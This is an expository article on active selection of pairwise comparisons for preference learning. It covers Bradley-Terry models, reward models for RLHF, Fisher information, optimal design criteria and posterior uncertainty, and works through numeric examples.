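# Choosing which comparisons to show human raters: active selection, Thompson sampling and the quality of preference estimates

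## Learning preferences from comparisons on a limited budget

Preference learning from comparisons is a family of statistical methods that use raters' choices between options to score each option. A rater sees two or more options side by side and picks the better one. The options can be essays, survey items, chatbot replies, or whole language models on a public leaderboard. From many such picks, a statistical model estimates each option's strength, a number on a hidden scale that expresses how much raters prefer it.

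In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of good human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. Because of this cost, raters judge only a small part of the possible combinations, and somebody has to choose which part. In an adaptive design, the answers so far guide the choice of the next option set, the two or more options shown together in one question. Thompson sampling is a well-known rule of this kind, which draws one plausible set of option strengths at random and treats it as true. Any such rule also determines which options raters rarely see.

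### Comparing and scoring

Raters can also be asked for scores instead of comparisons. A score from 0 to 100 seems to carry more information than a comparison, which has only two possible answers, and two scores also show which option won. By this reasoning, comparisons could never do better than scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person either a version that asked for numbers or a version that asked which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both versions.

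People ordered distances between cities wrongly 46% of the time when they estimated each distance as a number, and 17% of the time when they compared the distances directly. The error rates were 18% and 6% for the areas of circles, and 46% and 40% for counts of spelling mistakes. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. Comparisons seem to produce fewer errors because people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them. Scores are also calibrated inconsistently, since some raters are more generous than others and a rater's standards may change over time.

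Something similar holds for AI judges. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), a scale built from five AI judges' comparisons agreed with human ratings of emotion more often than direct scores from AI judges did, by 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

Comparisons show only which option is better, not how good either one is. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a "poor" method that reliably beats a "very poor" one. A single comparison also yields at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues showed that the error of the final estimates shrinks with the number of answers at the same rate for ratings and comparisons, up to constant factors, so which is better for a given task depends on the noise in each answer. *Selecting the Best Few with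 Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines the two, using quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to sort a large pool roughly and then comparisons to separate the good candidates.

### From answers to strengths

The usual bridge from answers to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $s_i$ for the strength of option $i$. The model gives the chance that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ as

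$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Two equally strong options each win half the time, and the stronger one wins more often as the gap widens. Take five options, A to E, with these true strengths:

| Option | Strength | Chance that A beats it | Chance that a rater picks it from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | – | 0.44 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
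| C | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| D | -0.5 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| E | -2.0 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In practice nobody knows the true strengths, and an analyst has to work back to them from the answers. The standard method is maximum likelihood. If $w_m$ is the winner and $l_m$ the loser of comparison $m$, the log-likelihood of $M$ independent answers is

$$\ell(s)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{w_m}-s_{l_m})}},$$

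and the estimates are the strengths that make this sum as large as possible. Suppose the only data are 100 comparisons of A with B, and A wins 57. The best-fitting gap is log(57/43), or 0.28, close to the true 0.3. Had A won 62 times, which luck alone could easily bring about, the estimate would have been 0.49.

The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength leaves each probability unchanged, and the answers cannot reveal where zero lies. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the two usual ways to fix the zero point, which are to make the strengths sum to zero or to set one reference option to zero. Neither gives the numbers an absolute meaning, because a person who likes every option can give the same answers as one who dislikes them all.

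Estimating the gap between two options requires a chain of comparisons connecting them. If raters compare A only with B, and D only with E, their answers give no information about the gap between A and D. Estimation also fails when an option wins every comparison it is in, because the likelihood keeps rising with that option's strength and the estimate grows without limit. A penalty on extreme values prevents this, as does a prior distribution, which is set before any answers arrive and describes how large strengths are likely to be.

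The same chain lets an answer about one pair shift the estimates of others. Goldberger and Rudi give an example that fits the five options well. Raters have preferred A to B and C to D, and one now prefers B to C. The estimate of B rises, which raises A's, and the estimate of C falls, which lowers D's, even though neither A nor D was in the last comparison.

For option sets of three or more, the corresponding model is the multinomial logit. The chance that a rater picks $i$ from the set $S$ is

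$$P(i \mid S)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}}.$$

Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, derives the model by assuming that each option has a fixed strength plus a random disturbance from an extreme-value distribution, and that the rater picks the option with the highest total. With two options, the formula becomes Bradley-Terry. From the set A, B and C, a rater would pick A with probability 0.47, B with 0.35 and C with 0.17. The log-likelihood is again the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed choices. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, notes that it is strictly concave, so once the zero point is fixed, an optimizer cannot get stuck on a false peak. If raters rank the whole set, the Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of such choices, in which the rater picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on.

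This convenience depends on an assumption called "independence from irrelevant alternatives": the odds of A against B stay at 1.35 to 1 whatever else is in the set. Rodríguez's counterexample is a town where half the travellers take the train and the other half divide evenly between red and blue buses. If the blue buses were withdrawn, their passengers would presumably take the red ones, leaving an even split between train and bus. But the model predicts two to one for the train. Two nearly identical chatbot replies, shown together with a third, could cause the same problem.

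### Reward models

With 100 essays, an analyst can give each essay its own strength and estimate 100 numbers. A language model can produce an endless supply of replies to any prompt, and nearly all of them are new. Developers therefore fit a reward model: a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a predicted strength $r_\theta(x,y)$, which the field calls a reward. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. Training minimises, over all the collected comparisons,

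$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r))}},$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with the sign reversed.

All prompts and replies share the same parameters $\theta$. A rater's answer comparing two poems about a goldfish changes $\theta$, and so changes the predicted strength of every other poem and, to some degree, of everything else the network might score. This lets a reward model score replies no rater has seen, but its scores for kinds of reply that raters never saw depend entirely on extrapolation from other kinds.

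The reward model then stands in for the raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Because the reward is only a proxy, hard optimisation will find replies that the reward model scores wrongly. A penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, therefore discourages large changes to the language model. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of the reward model, which generates N replies and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

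### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system collects answers and refits its model in turns. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, ran the loop in a form that shows each step clearly:

1. Generate candidates. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 replies.
2. Predict strengths. The current reward model scored the candidates, in some versions with a measure of its own uncertainty.
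3. Select an option set. A selection rule picked two of the 100.
4. Collect the answer. The rater in these experiments was simulated: a larger reward model, fitted to existing preference data, supplied two strengths, and the program drew the answer from the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. Refit. After every 32 answers the reward model trained again on its stock of recent comparisons, and the loop returned to the first step.

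Without the third step the system would send the rater two replies at random, which Dwaracherla and colleagues describe as the standard practice.

In that experiment the language model that wrote the candidates never changed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update both the language model and the reward model after each batch of 64 prompts, again with a simulated rater. For every prompt, the current language model writes sixteen replies, and the rater compares two of them. The candidates improve as the model does, whereas a fixed model keeps producing the same sort of reply. A school comparing pupils' essays doesn't need to generate candidates, because the pupils have already written them.

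The third step matters because there are so many pairs. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 options give 4,950. Dwaracherla and colleagues show the rater one of those 4,950 pairs for each prompt. Essay marking has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 sets of essay-style comparisons, which found that about ten comparisons per piece of work were generally enough for a reliable scale. For 100 essays, that is at most 1,000 comparisons, about a fifth of the number of possible pairs.

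The number of possible comparisons grows much larger when each comparison includes more options. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four options from 100. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) found that even fast methods for computing an optimal design become impractical if they must go through every subset, so their algorithm searches randomly chosen subsets instead.

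### Finding the best, or estimating them all

Whether a pair is worth a rater's time depends on what the answers are for. Goldberger and Rudi want to find the best few options in a large pool, such as job applicants or product ideas. They judge a method by its expected opportunity cost, which is how far the options it selects fall short of the truly best ones in strength, on average. With the five options above, the shortfall is 0.3 if B is chosen as the winner and 3.5 if E is. (A stricter criterion, the probability of correct selection, counts both choices equally as failures.) For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether E's strength is -2.0 or -4.0, and comparing D with E is nearly useless.

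A school that marks essays by comparison, however, needs an accurate result for every pupil, for the one who wrote essay E as much as the one who wrote A. Jayasinghe and colleagues therefore aim to estimate the full ranking, and point out that earlier look-ahead methods for choosing pairs targeted only the best option or the top few.

Finding the best reply and estimating the quality of every reply call for different comparisons. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax, a rule that picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across plausible reward models, can use queries to refine the estimate of a reply that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling, which forms a pair from the best options under two separate random draws, keeps more of the queries for likely winners. This objection to infomax holds if the goal is to find the best reply, but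 estimating every reply well requires refining the estimates of poor ones too.

In language-model training, how much of the ranking must be right depends on the method. Best-of-N sampling needs only the top to be right. But the training procedure of Asghari and colleagues repeatedly pairs the replies with the highest and lowest predicted rewards out of sixteen, so its updates also depend on the estimates for bad replies. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe more generally in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers fit a reward model to predict comparisons and then use it for something else, and that this mismatch can make the trained system behave worse.

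### Four measures of quality

Accuracy is typically measured by the average squared difference between estimated and true strengths, with both lists centred on zero. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, also use a second measure, the error in the estimated gap between each pair of options, weighted by how often raters compared that pair. The choice of measure matters for adaptive designs, because a design that almost never shows option E can do well on the weighted measure even when its estimate of E is far off.

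Ranking quality concerns only the order. A common measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. One set of estimates can be much more accurate than another yet have a lower tau. If the estimates put A at 1.3 and B at 1.4 and get the rest right, the average squared error is only 0.016, but tau drops from 1 to 0.8 because one pair in ten is reversed. If instead everything is right except E, which is estimated at -0.6, the order is perfect but the average squared error is 0.31, about twenty times as large.

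Interval coverage is how often a method's stated intervals contain the true values. If a method attaches a 95% interval to each strength, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value over many repetitions. Coverage of options is how well the collected comparisons reach all the options that someone will later ask about. A method that never shows E to raters, but gives it a very wide interval to reflect the missing data, can have good interval coverage and poor coverage of options. Conversely, if the choice model is wrong, as with the buses, the intervals will be narrow and miss the true values even when raters have seen every option hundreds of times.

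Measuring accuracy, ranking quality and interval coverage requires the true strengths, which are known only when the rater is simulated. Even with simulated raters, researchers often report other measures. Dwaracherla and colleagues, for example, mainly report a win rate, which is the average chance that the simulated rater prefers the reward model's top-scoring reply out of 100 to an ordinary reply from Gemini Nano. The win rate measures how well the reward model finds good replies, and a model could do well on it while badly misestimating the quality of replies it would never select.

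## How much one comparison reveals about each option

Before a rater answers, an adaptive rule must predict how much the answer would improve the estimates. The standard measure is Fisher information. With many answers, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately the inverse of the Fisher information, so doubling the information roughly halves the variance.

### The information in one answer

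Let $g=s_i-s_j$ be the gap between two options and $p$ the chance that $i$ wins. Let $u$ be 1 if $i$ wins and 0 if $j$ wins. The log-likelihood of the answer is $u\log p+(1-u)\log(1-p)$. In the Bradley-Terry model $dp/dg=p(1-p)$, so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $g$ is $u-p$. The Fisher information about $g$ is the variance of this derivative, $p(1-p)$.

To cover all the strengths at once, let $z$ be a vector with 1 in the place of option $i$, -1 in the place of $j$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $g=z^\top s$. The information matrix of one comparison is then

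$$I=p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

The same formula holds for a reward model that scores a reply as a weighted sum of features. Here $z$ is the difference between the two replies' feature vectors, and the formula measures how much the comparison reveals about the weights.

The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25, when either option is equally likely to win. In the running example it is 0.244 for A against B, 0.149 for D against E, and 0.028 for A against E. The estimated gap between two options has a variance of $1/(n\,p(1-p))$ after $n$ comparisons of that pair, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes about 102 comparisons of A with B, 168 of D with E, or 879 of A with E.

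A near-tie is informative because its outcome is sensitive to the gap between the options. If the gap between A and B grew by 0.1, A's chance of winning would rise by 2.4 percentage points. The same increase between A and E would raise A's chance by only 0.3 points. Answers about A and E are also less noisy, since A nearly always wins, but this only partly compensates because the noise is 2.9 times smaller while the shift is 8.6 times smaller.

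Raters therefore learn most about a weak option by comparing it with its near neighbours. A comparison of E carries 0.149 units of information against D, 0.070 against C, 0.038 against B and 0.028 against A. If the other four strengths are already well known, one comparison of E with D is worth more than five with A. (Using earlier answers to match options of similar strength can bias the estimates, a problem for a later section.)

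When the reward depends on features, comparing two almost identical replies reveals almost nothing about the weights, even though the replies nearly tie, because $z$ is close to zero. A larger difference in features can make the comparison more informative even though it makes the answer more predictable. If the reward depends on a single feature and the system can make two replies differ in it by any amount, the information about the weight is greatest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better reply wins 92% of the time.

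### Comparisons as a network

The information from independent comparisons adds up. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times raters compare $i$ and $j$, the total information is a matrix with off-diagonal entries $-n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ and diagonal entries that make each row sum to zero (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011, *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model*). This matrix is the Laplacian $L$ of a weighted network in which the options are nodes and each compared pair is a link with weight $n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$.

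This allows a translation into electrical circuits. Treat each link as a wire whose conductance is its weight, so that its resistance is one over the weight. The effective resistance between two options is the voltage needed to drive one unit of current from one to the other through the whole network:

$$R_{ij}=z^\top L^{+}z,$$

where $L^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, needed because $L$ has no ordinary inverse while the zero point is free. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that in large, sufficiently well-connected networks the estimated gap is approximately normal around the true gap, with variance $R_{ij}$.

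Variances then follow the usual circuit rules for resistances, so variances in series add. Suppose raters compare each neighbouring pair (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with E) 100 times. The variance of the gap between A and E is 0.041 + 0.045 + 0.051 + 0.067 = 0.204, a standard error of 0.45. Using all 400 comparisons directly on A and E would give a standard error of 0.30. Using 200 on A with D and 200 on D with E would give 0.28, which is slightly better. Comparing through one intermediate option can therefore improve the estimate even when nothing is known in advance, but going through every option wastes comparisons if this gap is the only one that matters.

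Parallel routes between two options lower the resistance between them. If raters add 100 comparisons of A with E to the chain, the standard error of the gap between A and E drops from 0.45 to 0.36. The standard error between A and B also drops, from 0.202 to 0.195, without any new comparisons of A with B. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) states that, in a related model with normally distributed errors, adding a comparison never increases the effective resistance between any two options. It also cautions that the distribution of the estimates changes when earlier answers determine which pairs raters compare.

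*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that a network's resistance limits how accurate any method can be, including maximum likelihood. When raters compare each linked pair many times, the lowest achievable relative error scales with the square root of the resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

Han and colleagues show that in a well-connected network where raters compare each pair at most once, the unweighted resistance between two options is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons that include option $i$. The precision of the estimated gap between two options then depends mostly on how often raters have seen each one, rather than on which options they were compared with.

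In a lopsided network, resistance alone can understate the error in the estimated gap between two heavily used options. Suppose raters compare each of 100 new language models ten times with each of two reference models, and make no other comparisons. The unweighted resistance between the two references is 0.002, but between any two new models it is 0.1, fifty times as much. The estimated gap between the references therefore looks extremely precise. But the error bound of Han and colleagues has a second term, which comes from the curvature of the likelihood and depends on how well connected the whole network is. For the two references, this term can be larger than the resistance term.

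### When there is no finite estimate

If no link joins two groups of options, the resistance between them is infinite. Shifting all the scores in one group by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so it has no unique maximum. Even in a connected network, the likelihood may have no finite maximum, as in the earlier example of an option that wins every comparison. Yan and colleagues give the exact condition for a unique, finite maximum, which goes back to Ford (1957). However the options are divided into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once. If A and B have won every comparison with C, D and E, then raising the scores of A and B by the same amount always increases the likelihood, even if A and B have each lost to the other.

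This happens easily when raters see unevenly matched pairs. If raters compare E only with A, 20 times, E loses every time with probability 0.55. If they compare it only with D instead, the probability is 0.02. Yan and colleagues simulated about 100 competitors in five groups, with each competitor meeting everyone in its own group and in adjacent groups once. When the strengths spanned a range of about 3.5, as A to E do, the condition failed in 4% of 10,000 runs. With a range of 4.6, it failed in 37% of runs, and with ten groups, which meant fewer pairs met, it failed in 88%.

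When an option wins every comparison, the raters' answers put no upper limit on its score. An analyst can add a prior or a penalty, but the option's estimated lead over the rest then depends partly on which prior or penalty they chose. Cattelan lists two ways to keep the estimate finite: Mease's penalised likelihood and Firth's method for reducing the bias of maximum likelihood.

### Larger option sets

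When a rater picks one option from a set $S$, the information matrix under the multinomial logit model is

$$I_S=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top,$$

where $p$ lists the chance of each option being picked. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, point out that this too is a network Laplacian. One question links every pair in the set at once, and the link between $i$ and $j$ has weight $p_ip_j$.

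For the set A, B and C, the weights are 0.167 for A and B, 0.083 for A and C, and 0.061 for B and C. Each is smaller than the weight of a separate question about that pair, but the rater supplies all three with one answer. After 300 questions about the whole set, the standard errors of the three gaps would be 0.129, 0.162 and 0.169. After 100 questions about each pair, they would be 0.169, 0.179 and 0.174. Asking about the whole set therefore gives smaller standard errors for all three gaps, with the largest improvement for the gap between the two strongest options, A and B.

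This gain is limited. The link weights from one question about $k$ options add up to at most $(1-1/k)/2$, which is 0.25 for a pair, 0.375 for four options, and never more than 0.5. Weak options also gain little. When a rater picks from all five options, E wins so rarely that its loss provides little information. Its links to the other four have a combined weight of only 0.013, less than a tenth of what one comparison with D would provide.

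*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that when raters name only the winner, the number of questions needed to find a nearly best option grows at the same rate for larger sets as for pairs. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves the same for ranking all the options. If raters instead rank the top $m$ options in each set, the number of questions needed falls by a factor of about $m$.

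That gain assumes the Plackett-Luce model, in which the choices that make up a ranking are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) expresses doubt that people rank this way. Under the model, one ranking of a set with several copies of A and B would yield several independent comparisons of the two, but a person would be unlikely to judge each pair of copies independently. A longer ranking also takes a rater more time, which the number of questions doesn't measure.

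### D-optimal and G-optimal designs

A design divides the budget among the possible questions. If pair $ij$ gets a share $\lambda_{ij}$ of the comparisons, the average information per comparison is

$$M(\lambda)=\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,z_{ij}z_{ij}^\top.$$

One design may be better for some gaps and worse for others, so choosing between designs requires reducing the matrix to a single number. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$, after fixing one strength at zero, which minimises the volume of the joint confidence region for all the strengths. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predictions, which here are the estimated gaps.

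The determinant also has a network interpretation, which Röttger and colleagues use. Each way of joining all the options by links without forming a loop has a product of link weights, and the determinant is the sum of these products. It is zero if the network is disconnected and high if many strong routes connect the options.

A system can also apply these criteria one question at a time. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant of the total information by $1+p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})R_{ij}$. The D-optimal choice is therefore the pair with the largest product of information and current variance, while the simplest G-optimal rule takes the pair with the largest variance. For the chain with 100 comparisons of each neighbouring pair, some of the values are:

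| Pair | True gap | Information in one comparison | Standard error of the gap | Rise in determinant from one more comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.197 | 0.29 | 1.7% |
| A and D | 2.0 | 0.105 | 0.37 | 1.4% |
| A and E | 3.5 | 0.028 | 0.45 | 0.6% |
| D and E | 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.26 | 1.0% |

The G-optimal rule picks A and E, the pair whose gap is least certain. Comparing them would reduce that uncertainty very slowly, so the D-optimal rule picks A and C instead.

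The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem gives a test for whether a design is D-optimal. With $m$ options and $R_{ij}$ calculated from $M$, the product $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})R_{ij}$ must be at most $m-1$ for every pair and exactly $m-1$ for every pair in use. The chain fails this test because the product for the pair A and C exceeds $m-1$. When the answers are equally noisy for every pair, D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same.

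*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) shows that if a D-optimal design uses only $m-1$ pairs, the fewest that can connect $m$ options, those pairs form a chain. For evenly spaced options, a chain in order of strength becomes optimal once neighbours are about 1.1 apart. In simulations, Röttger and colleagues also found that as strengths spread out, the best design used fewer pairs, and comparing every pair equally often became less efficient.

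For larger sets, Thekumparampil and colleagues search only random subsets. Röttger and colleagues instead rewrite the problem so that it has one unknown for each pair of options. With sets of four from 100 options, this reduces the number of unknowns from almost four million to 4,950, although the number of constraints stays large.

A more basic difficulty is that $p_{ij}$ depends on the strengths, which the experiment is meant to find. A design can use the current estimates of the strengths or plan for the worst case. In the experiments of *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), a D-optimal design based on estimates did much worse than one based on the true values, which are unknown in practice.

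### Choosing all the pairs in advance

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) apply optimal design to a pool of prompts, each with several replies. They select every pair before any rater answers because they consider it impractical to wait for each label before choosing the next pair. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that each reply has a known vector of $d$ features, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, with weight vector $\theta$. They also assume that $\theta$ and every feature vector have length at most 1.

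The method, ODPO, has four steps:

1. List the feature difference $z$ for every pair of replies to the same prompt.
2. Find shares for these pairs that nearly minimise the largest value of $z^\top V^{-1}z$, where $V$ is the average of $zz^\top$ under the shares. This is G-optimal design without the factor $p(1-p)$.
3. Send each chosen pair to raters in proportion to its share, repeating pairs if necessary.
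4. Fit the weights once by penalised maximum likelihood, and pick the reply with the highest predicted reward for each prompt.

Leaving out $p(1-p)$ removes the need to know the strengths. Under these assumptions this loses little, because no gap between strengths can exceed 2, so $p(1-p)$ always lies between 0.105 and 0.25.

Scheid and colleagues measure failure by simple regret, which is the largest gap, across all prompts, between the reward of the best reply and the reward of the reply the method picks. With $T$ comparisons, the optimal design keeps the uncertainty in every direction below about $\sqrt{d/T}$. The error in the weights contributes another factor of about $\sqrt d$, so expected regret is at most of order $d/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that every method has regret of at least this order on some problem.

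The guarantee therefore describes how fast the error shrinks, but a developer can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. The constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower bound. With 100 features, even ignoring the logarithmic factor, it takes more than two million comparisons for the upper bound to fall below 2, the largest possible shortfall. Scheid and colleagues say that datasets usually contain 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons, and they report no experiments.

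The method also needs the whole pool at the start. If prompts arrive one by one and the system must choose a pair for each as it arrives, the paper proves that no algorithm can make regret shrink to zero for every possible sequence of prompts.

### Deciding which reply is better

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs depend only on how wide the confidence intervals are, not on where they lie. They want a reward model that correctly predicts the preferred reply for every pair in a pool, which requires only the correct sign for each gap. In the chain above, the 95% interval for A minus E would be the widest, running from about 2.6 to 4.4, but it lies entirely above zero, so raters don't need to compare A and E again. The interval for A minus B would run from -0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, so their order is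 still uncertain.

Their ideal design minimises the largest ratio of standard error to gap size across all pairs. This design depends on the unknown weights, so their first algorithm approaches it in rounds. After a warm-up with a G-optimal design, the algorithm keeps a list of undecided pairs and focuses on reducing their uncertainty. It removes a pair once the estimated gap exceeds a threshold, which halves each round. When the list is empty, raters answer all the questions from these rounds a second time, and the final model uses only the new answers. This roughly doubles the number of labels, but it is needed because the confidence bound in the proof does not hold for adaptively chosen data.

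Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of labels matches the minimum any method needs, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the largest gap. The constant is 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, and 19 if gaps reach 5.

The second algorithm is a greedy rule. For each pair, it subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the half-width of the confidence interval, then selects the pair with the largest result. In the chain, with 95% intervals, this gives 0.10 for A and B and a negative number for every other pair. With the same data, the G-optimal rule selects A and E, the D-optimal rule selects A and C, and the greedy rule selects A and B.

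Zhao and Jun construct a case in which the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. It has $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. A G-optimal rule cycles through all the pairs until it has settled the hardest one, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

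Their experimental results are less dramatic. They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, using the stored labels instead of asking new raters. They took features from a frozen language model, Gemma 2, and added labels in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, started slowly but nearly caught up.

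They then used each reward model to choose the best of eight replies to 1,000 new prompts, and two AI judges scored the choices. On average, the greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets, but some of the confidence intervals for these differences included zero. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones.

Zhao and Jun tested the first algorithm only with simulated answers, on 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had large gaps, between 0.61 and 1.00, and 40 had gaps below 0.1. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm had settled the order of more pairs than any alternative, by a criterion that compares each estimated gap with its uncertainty. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it used its labels on the 40 small-gap pairs. Those pairs all had similar features, so the labels gave little information about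 the other features. But the version of the first algorithm that Zhao and Jun ran reuses its adaptively collected answers, so their proof does not cover it.

Whether their objection matters depends on how much harm a wrong order does. The number of labels needed to order two options is proportional to one over the square of the gap between them, so the closest pairs use most of the labels, yet confusing A with B loses only 0.3 in strength. Scheid and colleagues chose simple regret partly because the gap between two replies can be arbitrarily small. Zhao and Jun respond that simple regret ignores mistakes among the replies below the best, which a reward model should also rank correctly. For a school that needs accurate marks, the width of the intervals matters even where the order is clear.

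Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses this question with a criterion for choosing pairs that is tied directly to the trained model's performance.

These calculations are simplest when the features stay fixed. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to a neural reward model by treating only the weights of its last layer as unknown. When the rest of the network also learns, each new batch of answers changes the features, and the information matrix is only a local approximation. Researchers have not fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026).

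## Estimating uncertainty and picking the most informative comparison

A reward model may give two replies an equal chance of winning because raters are split, in which case further answers would keep coming out about even. It may also do so because it has learned from too few similar comparisons, and a few more answers would settle the question. Statisticians call disagreement among raters aleatoric uncertainty and a lack of data epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as answers accumulate, so a rule for choosing comparisons has to measure it separately.

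### Split raters and missing data

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that people could take for a rabbit or a duck. If a conventional neural network gives each label a probability of 0.5, its output doesn't show whether people disagree about the drawing or the network lacks data.

Raters often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. When the simulated rater of Dwaracherla and colleagues is asked the same question twice, its answers match only 62% of the time on average, as they would for a pair in which one reply wins about 74% of the time. They attribute this mostly to differences between people, since one person would rarely contradict their own earlier answer. A model could predict some of this variation if it were given the rater's identity, which a model of the average rater is not.

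Suppose an ensemble of four reward models, all fitted to the same answers, predicts how likely the first reply is to win in each of two pairs. Raters have judged many pairs like the first, the "split pair", and the models predict 0.52, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.48. Raters have seen nothing like the second, the "untested pair", and the models predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Both averages are 0.5. If a rater picks the first reply in either pair, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the models that assigned that choice a higher probability. The average prediction rises to 0.82 for the untested pair, but only to 0.501 for the split pair.

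### Approximating the posterior

The posterior is the probability distribution over strengths given a prior and the answers so far, and it describes epistemic uncertainty completely. But a normal prior combined with Bradley-Terry answers gives a posterior with no simple formula, so analysts have to approximate it or sample from it.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there:

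$$\theta \mid \text{answers} \;\approx\; N(\hat\theta,\,H^{-1}),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the most probable set of strengths and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $\hat\theta$. For the Bradley-Terry model, $H$ is the information matrix of the previous section plus a term for the prior.

The Laplace approximation is poor when answers are few and one-sided. Suppose a new option wins its first three comparisons with a rival, and the prior for the gap between them is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The approximation is centred on a gap of 2.35 and gives an 8% chance that the new option is weaker. The exact posterior is skewed towards larger gaps, with a mean of 3.0 and only a 3% chance that the new option is weaker.

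Such errors can affect which question a system selects. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) measured this effect on a medical classification dataset. Questions chosen with a Laplace approximation carried 42% less information on average than the best question available. With expectation propagation, a normal approximation that takes more computation, the loss was 7.5%.

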